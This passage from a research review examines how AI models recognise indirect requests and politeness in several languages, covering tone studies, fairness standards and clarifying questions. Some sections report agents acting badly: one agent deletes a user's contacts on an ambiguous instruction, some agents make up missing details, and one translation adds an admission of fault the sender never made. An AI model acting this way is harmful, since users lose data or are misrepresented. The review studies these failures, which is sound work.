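English-speaking users scored 0.081 for negative words such as "not". This means that if 30% of a user's messages contained such a word overall, about 38% would contain one after ChatGPT had used one. The users' average score across all the small grammatical words was 0.035, almost the same as the 0.036 in a collection of everyday conversations between people. Users also converged in the other seven languages, with scores from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian, but Blevins had conversations between people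 for comparison only in English.

This is compatible with the customer-service result, because copying someone's use of pronouns and prepositions is largely unconscious. People may leave out "I'm sorry to bother you" when they remember they are talking to a program, but still keep habits they never think about. If routine request forms are among those habits, people should keep using them too.

Users may also forget that they are talking to a program as the conversation goes on. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, studied about 295,000 English chatbot conversations from 2023 and found that "please" became more common from the first message to the second, then less common again. They suggest that people first write as if they were operating a machine, then switch to a more human style once it has replied like a person. Alternatively, the people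 who stop after one message may be more brusque, which would leave a politer group writing the second messages.

People's courtesy towards AI assistants differs by country. The polling company YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in mid-2025, and KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* gives the overall share who regularly say "please" or "thank you" to AI as 43%. According to Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025), the share was 55.5% in the United Arab Emirates, 54.1% in Mexico and 50.2% in India. These comparisons are imperfect because the figures are self-reported and Danish, for example, has no single everyday word for "please". LMU's *Philosophy* (2025), a news release from the University of Munich, describes a study in which people in Japan treated robots and AI agents more respectfully than people in Western societies did,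 which suggests that some people think machines deserve consideration. Neither result is about hints, and saying "please" to a chatbot makes a request easier to recognise, as Blum-Kulka's participants showed.

Settling the objection would require chat logs in several languages, coded for directness. The collection that Šekrst and Karlić used has logs in 101 languages, but they coded only the English part, and they warn that a yes-or-no label for politeness would not work for Japanese or Korean. *Exploring Gender-Associated Patterns of Politeness and Directness in EFL Students' Prompts* applies the CCSARP framework to prompts by learners of English, but only to compare men and women. Nobody appears to have coded prompts in several languages for directness, so it remains untested whether Korean or Persian speakers hint to assistants more than English speakers do.

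### Recovering the request and answering it well

People often confuse whether a model identifies a request with whether the user's tone changes the quality of the answer. If a student pastes in an essay and the model praises it when she wanted corrections, the model has missed the request. If she writes "Correct this, you useless machine" and the model corrects fewer mistakes than it would have if she had asked politely, it has identified the request but done a worse job.

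Zhang and Yu also tested the first problem. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to identify what customers wanted from 13,000 messages to human agents, then tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. Adding terse and elaborate versions of the training messages improved accuracy by 2.9%. This also tripled the training data, which may have helped by itself, but training on the terse versions alone lowered accuracy by 2.6%. Rewriting the customers' messages in a more polished style before giving them to the model lowered accuracy by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting lost details. Developers therefore cannot rely on another program to solve the problem by tidying up what users type.

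How well a model understands what a user implies affects the quality of its answer. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that larger models interpret implied meanings more like people do, and that people rated answers as more relevant when the prompt had pointed the model to what the user was implying. Studies of tone test something different, because their prompts usually state the task directly and vary only the politeness of the wording.

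*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study across languages. Its prompt collection, PLUM, has 500 prompts each in English, Hindi and Spanish, divided equally among five tones. The researchers gave each prompt to five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite one and once after a rude one. Programs scored the 22,500 answers from 0 to 1 on eight qualities, such as coherence, readability and lack of toxicity. The next table gives the average of the five models' published scores.

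| Tone | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly ("Could you please help me understand ...?") | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Apologetic ("I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain ...?") | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Challenging ("Seriously? You don't already know ...?") | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending ("You probably do not even understand ...") | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
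| Plain command ("Explain ...") | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

In Mehta and colleagues' table, the plain command did best in English and the friendly request worst, although they say that polite prompts improve answers by up to 11%. Llama 3 did show a difference of about that size, scoring 10.6% higher after a polite English conversation than after a rude one. When only the tone of the prompt varied, its best English score came from the challenging tone.

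They also conclude that models do best when the tone of a request fits the manners of the language's culture, which they take to be deferential for Hindi and assertive for Spanish. All five models scored highest with the challenging tone in Spanish, but only two of the five did best with the apologetic tone in Hindi. Culture is a poor explanation even for the Spanish result, because few Spanish speakers would consider "Seriously? You don't already know?" a good way to ask for help.

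The scores are also unsafe for comparing languages. One of the eight measures is the Flesch formula for English readability:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Spanish words tend to have more syllables than English ones, so an equally readable Spanish answer gets a lower readability score. An answer with 15 words per sentence scores about 65 if its words average 1.5 syllables, but about 22 if they average 2. Mehta and colleagues convert this score to a scale from 0 to 1 and average it with seven other measures, so the difference in this example lowers the average by 0.053 points. The whole gap between English and Spanish is only 0.064. None of the eight measures assesses whether the answer is true, and because the prompts state requests directly, the study doesn't test whether models understand hints.

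An earlier study, *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), did measure correct answers. The researchers wrote instructions at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, had native speakers rank them, and placed them before more than 5,000 exam questions in each language. They concluded that the best level of politeness depends on the language. GPT-3.5's results fit this conclusion. It scored highest with the most polite wording in English, a middling one in Chinese and a fairly rude one in Japanese. But GPT-4 scored highest at the fourth level in all three languages, and in Japanese its best and worst scores were only 2.4 points apart. The levels may not match exactly between languages, but these results give no evidence that GPT-4 had learned separate politeness norms for each.

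Extreme rudeness could lower scores more. Llama 2's score fell from 55% at the second most polite level in English to 28% at the rudest, close to the 25% that guessing would give. Newer results are mixed on whether rudeness lowers or raises accuracy. Asia Business Daily's *Tried Saying "Please" to Be Polite* describes an experiment at Pennsylvania State University in which GPT-4o answered impolite questions more accurately than polite ones.

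The cooking study found larger effects on length. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 18,000 conversations between a model playing the cook and one of three small models playing the assistant. Cooks who imitated the question-asking participants got up to 90% more words and up to 38% more pieces of information than cooks who imitated the hyper-efficient ones. But the researchers added up everything the assistant said at each step of the recipe, and a cook who asks two questions will normally hear more than one who types "next". Some of the effect therefore probably comes from what the cooks asked rather than how politely they asked it.

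### When people are talking to each other

The objection that users word their requests plainly does not apply when the model handles what people say to one another. Assistants now summarise email, translate messages and take notes in meetings. Even when the user types "Summarise this", the model still has to interpret a hint that one person wrote for another.

Suppose a Japanese client says in a meeting with a supplier:

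- *Sukejūru ga chotto kibishii desu ne.*
- schedule / (subject) / a little / strict / is / isn't it
- "The schedule is a little tight, isn't it?"

The client may be asking for a later deadline. If the AI note-taker writes "The client remarked that the schedule is tight", the note is accurate but the request is missing from the to-do list. A supplier at the meeting might have noticed the client's hesitation, but a colleague who reads only the notes can't hear the tone of voice or see the original wording, and doesn't know that the client may have made a request.

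An assistant can also mistake a friendly remark for a request. If an acquaintance writes "We must have lunch some time" just to be friendly, an email assistant could respond by proposing three dates. To tell whether the sender wants to make plans, the assistant needs information about the two people's relationship, but it may have only one message.

Someone translating the client's remark faces a choice that someone summarizing it can avoid. The translator can keep the hint, which an English reader might miss, or write "Could we move the deadline?", which commits the client to a request he left deniable. Neither choice is always right, and a careful translator might keep the remark and add a note.

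Most of the tests in the earlier sections resemble work with email, translation and meeting notes more than a chat with an assistant. The model interprets a remark that one person makes to another, such as a Korean wife to her husband or an Italian to his friend. Low scores are therefore a direct reason to worry about that work, but only indirect evidence about the prompts that people type for themselves, many of which are now fragments or blocks of pasted text.

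## What fair treatment requires and who bears the cost of a missed request

A model that misses more requests in Korean than in English does not necessarily treat Korean speakers unfairly, because Koreans may miss the same requests. Fairness could mean keeping any of three things equal across languages:

- Equal accuracy: the model recovers the same share of requests in every language.
- Equal shortfall: the model falls equally far short of native speakers in every language.
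- Equal cost: the model's mistakes cause users of every language the same amount of trouble, in extra messages and wrong actions.

In an invented example, native speakers recognize 95 of 100 indirect requests in language A and 78 of 100 in language B, perhaps because people hint more faintly in B. A model recognizes 92 in A and 78 in B. The model is 14 points less accurate in B, which violates equal accuracy to the disadvantage of B's speakers. But compared with native speakers, the model falls short only in A, by 3 points.

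The scores alone do not show how much extra work users do, because that also depends on how often they hint. If each missed hint requires one extra message, 100 hints lead to 8 extra messages in A and 22 in B. But if a typical user hints 100 times a month in A and only 30 times in B, that user sends 8 extra messages a month in A and about 7 in B. Nobody has counted how often speakers of different languages hint to assistants, so this calculation cannot yet be done with real figures.

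*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 pieces of computing research and lists "quality-of-service" harms as one of five main types. A service that misses more requests from some groups than from others fits this type, but the classification doesn't determine which of the three quantities should be equal, because that depends on the use.

Equal shortfall is the best standard for testing whether a model understands a language as well as its speakers do. It also suits tools that replace a human listener, such as an AI note-taker, because a human note-taker in language B would have missed 22 hints too. However, equal totals can hide different mistakes. The model might miss a request that everyone in the room understood and make up for it by correctly interpreting one that divided them, so testers should also compare the answers item by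 item.

For routine requests such as "Can you ...?", native speakers should score close to 100% in any language. Requiring equal accuracy across languages then gives almost the same result as requiring an equal shortfall from native speakers' scores, and equal accuracy is simpler to check. Requiring that mistakes harm users equally matters most when the assistant can act. If it deletes the wrong file, the user has lost the file even if a native speaker might have made the same mistake.

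A developer could meet any of these standards by making the model worse for the people it serves better, so each standard also needs a minimum level of performance.

### Repeating, rewording and switching to English

When a model misses a hint, the user has to repeat it or put it more plainly. This is an inference from the models' error rates, because the tests in the earlier sections did not track what users did next.

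*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested seven AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on the same simulated phone tasks in English and ten other languages. With a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.0 points lower outside English. The gap fell to 9.1 points when it had three attempts and needed only one success, but extra attempts did not narrow the gap for most of the other agents. The wording stayed the same each time, so the experiment does not show how much a user would gain by rephrasing.

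Some users may give up hinting and write commands instead. That may do them little harm with a chatbot, and many English-speaking ChatGPT users already write that way. It could do more harm in messages to other people. A Korean employee who learns that the office email assistant lists only the requests she states outright may start being just as direct with her director. This is also an inference.

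There is more evidence that people switch to English. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) found that students in Curaçao and Aruba, who use four languages in daily life, mostly wrote to a chatbot in English. But the chatbot had greeted them in English, and people tend to reply in the language in which they are addressed. *Beyond Bilingual* also cites an earlier study by Choi and colleagues, in which multilingual users avoided languages they did not expect the agent to handle.

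Switching to English can make the answers worse. On tasks set in a particular culture, *CulturALL* (2026) reports 36.4% accuracy with prompts translated into English, about 8 points lower than with the originals. Translation may have removed some of the cultural context. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) describes another risk, that a model may treat the language of a question as a clue to the user's country. A worker in Ankara who asks about her notice period in English could then get another country's rules and would have to spot the mistake herself. Nobody has yet measured how often this harms people.

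### Actions that fail or go too far

Several studies show that agents complete fewer tasks for people who do not write in English, though the tasks were not phrased as hints. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (Kubrak, El-Moselhy et al., 2026) found that models chose and used software tools 5–10% less accurately on average when users wrote in Arabic.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted a test of customer-service agents from English to Japanese, replacing names, addresses and currencies. On the 235 tasks they ran in both languages without further changes, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 2 points better in Japanese, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 32 points worse. Another model played the customer and followed its instructions less faithfully in Japanese, so some failures may not be the agents' fault. Still,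 the 32-point drop suggests that the loss falls mainly on people whose company or budget limits them to a small model.

Larger models may not solve the problem by themselves. Caciolai and colleagues compared four Qwen 3.5 models and found that English's lead over the average for the other languages grew from 8 points in the weakest model to 13 in the strongest. However, all the scores rose, and the gap narrowed slightly in proportion, as the average for the other languages went from about 55% of the English score to about 60%.

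One of their tasks shows how the fairness standards can conflict. A user with two American contacts says "Delete my contact from the US." In English, Claude Opus 4.7 asked what the user meant in all three runs. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, it deleted both contacts every time. Nouns in these languages don't have to be marked as singular or plural, so the translated sentence can also mean "Delete my contacts from the US." Caciolai and colleagues therefore classify this case as a translation defect, although they attribute 55% of Opus 4.7's overall gap to the agent itself.

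The agent may have done nothing wrong by the standard of equal shortfall, since a Japanese assistant might have read the sentence the same way. But the Japanese user is clearly worse off by the standard of equal cost, because she has permanently lost a contact she may have wanted to keep. The sentence is a direct request, and a hint is even more open to interpretation.

So far we can only infer that an assistant would act against a polite refusal. The models in *VakyArth* took the Hindi reply "Let's see, I'll try" as acceptance of an invitation. An assistant that made this mistake while organising a dinner might pay for a seat that nobody will use. The host would lose the money, and the person who had declined would have to refuse again, more bluntly, even though they never chose to use the assistant.

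### Drafts that change how people ask

Assistants also write requests for people, who may then send messages that do not sound like them. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language, asking for leave at short notice, objecting to a change of plan, and turning down a project. They wrote the first email without help. For the other two, they could call up an AI draft, which was direct for one email and deferential for the other, and edit it freely.

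The researchers measured style by translating the Japanese emails into English and then counting 20 kinds of marker, such as hedges, apologies and polite request forms, per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese participants used significantly more of these markers than the Americans. The table shows how far each group moved from its unaided style.

| Change in markers per 100 words | With the direct draft | With the deferential draft |
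|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts influence writers more when they clash with the writer's culture, but the figures have another possible explanation. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. People who send a draft almost unchanged will move further from their usual style the less the draft resembles it. Japanese participants actually kept slightly less of the direct draft (87%) than of the deferential one (90%).

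The experiment probably also overstates the change that Japanese users would normally experience. The researchers chose pairs of drafts that differed as much as possible, and all three direct drafts came from English prompts. Across the 54 drafts they considered, those from Japanese prompts had 10.5 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for those from English prompts, so models already adjust their style somewhat. The study found that people accept most of a draft even when its style is foreign to them, but it doesn't show whether this damages working relationships, since nobody sent the emails to a real boss.

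*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* tested whether better instructions make a translated message more suitable. GPT-4.5 translated five English workplace emails into Japanese with three different prompts. Fifty native speakers then rated each translation from 1 to 7 on how appropriate its politeness, directness and formality were, and on how willing they would be to do what it asked.

| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
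|---|---|---|
| Only asks for a translation | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Says that the reader is a Japanese supervisor and asks for a suitable tone | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also explains Japanese business etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Describing the reader in the prompt produced about two-thirds of the gain in appropriateness, but only the prompt that explained etiquette reliably increased willingness to comply. The gains were small, partly because the plain translations already scored well. With better prompts, the model replaced first names with surnames and intensified apologies and thanks, but it hardly changed how direct the emails were. Only one of the five emails was a request, so the study provides little evidence about requests in particular.

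That email also shows how adaptation can go too far. The American sender asks for a two-day extension because a colleague has not yet updated a dashboard. With the etiquette prompt, the translation added *watashi no kakunin busoku*, "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor may find this courteous, but the sender has now admitted a fault that was not in the original, and she will not know this if she cannot read Japanese.

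### When a model assumes too much

A model that assumes certain people speak indirectly may also infer requests they did not make, or ignore a plain yes. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* gives the example of a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. and answers *Kanō desu*, "It is possible", to signal hesitation. An assistant that always interpreted this phrase as hesitation would warn the boss of a delay even when the employee meant that the report could be ready.

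Teaching a model about a custom does not necessarily have this effect. The training that improved Llama 3's handling of Persian ritual politeness did not make it worse in situations where the ritual was out of place. The risk is greater when a model relies on who the user seems to be and gives too little weight to the situation.

In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 900 names from 30 cultures and found that models presume a user's culture from a first name, most strongly with Korean, Russian and Indian names. The questions covered topics such as food, clothing and rituals, so we can only infer that a model would also interpret more remarks as hints when the user has a Korean name. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of signalling a user's identity and found that the choice of cue can change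 a study's conclusions about bias, so results from names alone are weak evidence about other cues.

Correctly guessing someone's culture may not be enough to tell what they want, since people who share a language ask in different ways. When Sakai and colleagues asked which draft felt more natural, 19% of the Japanese participants chose the direct one and 22% of the Americans chose the deferential one. An assistant that picked the style by nationality would have been wrong for about one person in five.

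### Asking, adapting and letting users choose

A clarifying question lets the model avoid guessing. Whether it is worth asking depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that a model puts the chance that a remark is a request at *p*. Its options have these expected costs:

- acting: (1 − *p*) × the cost of an unwanted action
- doing nothing: *p* × the cost of a missed request
- asking: the cost of answering a question

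In an invented example, the probability *p* that the user is making a request is 0.8, a missed request causes 5 units of trouble and a question causes 1. If the action is easy to undo, so that an unwanted one causes only 2 units, acting causes 0.4 units on average and is the best choice. If the action is a deletion and a mistake causes 50 units, acting causes 10 on average, compared with 4 for doing nothing and 1 for asking, so the model should ask.

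A model can also ask some users more questions than others. If the same model were 99% sure of an equivalent English remark, acting would cost only 0.5, so the model would delete the file without asking. The Korean user would have to answer questions that the English user never sees. That is better than losing files, but it is still a disadvantage under equal cost.

Models tend to ask too few clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that they can recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but rarely ask what the user meant. They ask even less when the prompt includes retrieved documents, whether or not the question is ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises similar findings. In one test, ten models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation. In another, agents made up missing details instead of asking for them. An assistant with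 access to a user's email and calendar has plenty of such context, so it may be especially likely to guess.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) discusses the alternative of covering several interpretations in one answer. This saves a round of conversation but tends to produce long answers that are hard to use. It works for "Below is my essay", where a model could both correct the essay and comment on it, but not when the interpretations conflict, such as deleting a contact or keeping it.

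Adapting to the individual would save the user from answering questions. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested a simple form of this with measurement units. Models read a conversation containing a clue to the user's country, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac, and had to describe a picture in the units that the user would expect. The best model in each family identified the right country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but the models chose the right units much less reliably. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap in the stronger models.

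Units of measurement are an easy case because a country usually has one standard system. Even so, Miao and colleagues left out British distances and room sizes because people in Britain mix metric and imperial units. No country has a standard way of hinting, so the same instruction could lead a model to apply a stereotype more consistently.

Letting users state a preference avoids some of this guesswork. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* proposes selectable profiles such as "Japanese workplace", and its results suggest that even a brief description of the reader helps. But naming a culture does not always help. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), naming one in the prompt brought models' answers to value surveys no closer to that culture's, or moved them further away, for 19–29% of countries and territories. The models are old and the surveys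 did not involve requests, but a menu of nationalities could fail in the same way.

A model may also disregard what users say about themselves. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations with three small models in which users stated, for example, their gender and then discussed hobbies that people associate with another group. For some groups, the models' internal representation of the user shifted towards the stereotype despite what the user had said. The researchers could correct this by adjusting the models' internal activity, which ordinary users cannot do.

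A model would not need to know where a user comes from to follow a preference about behaviour, such as "Ask me before you act on a hint". Sakai and colleagues suggest that writing assistants could also learn from a user's past edits. Assistants that handle requests could similarly learn from corrections. If a user says "I was only mentioning it" after the assistant turns up the heating, it should be slower to act on her next remark about the cold. They did not test this, and they leave open whether assistants should adapt automatically or only when users tell them to.
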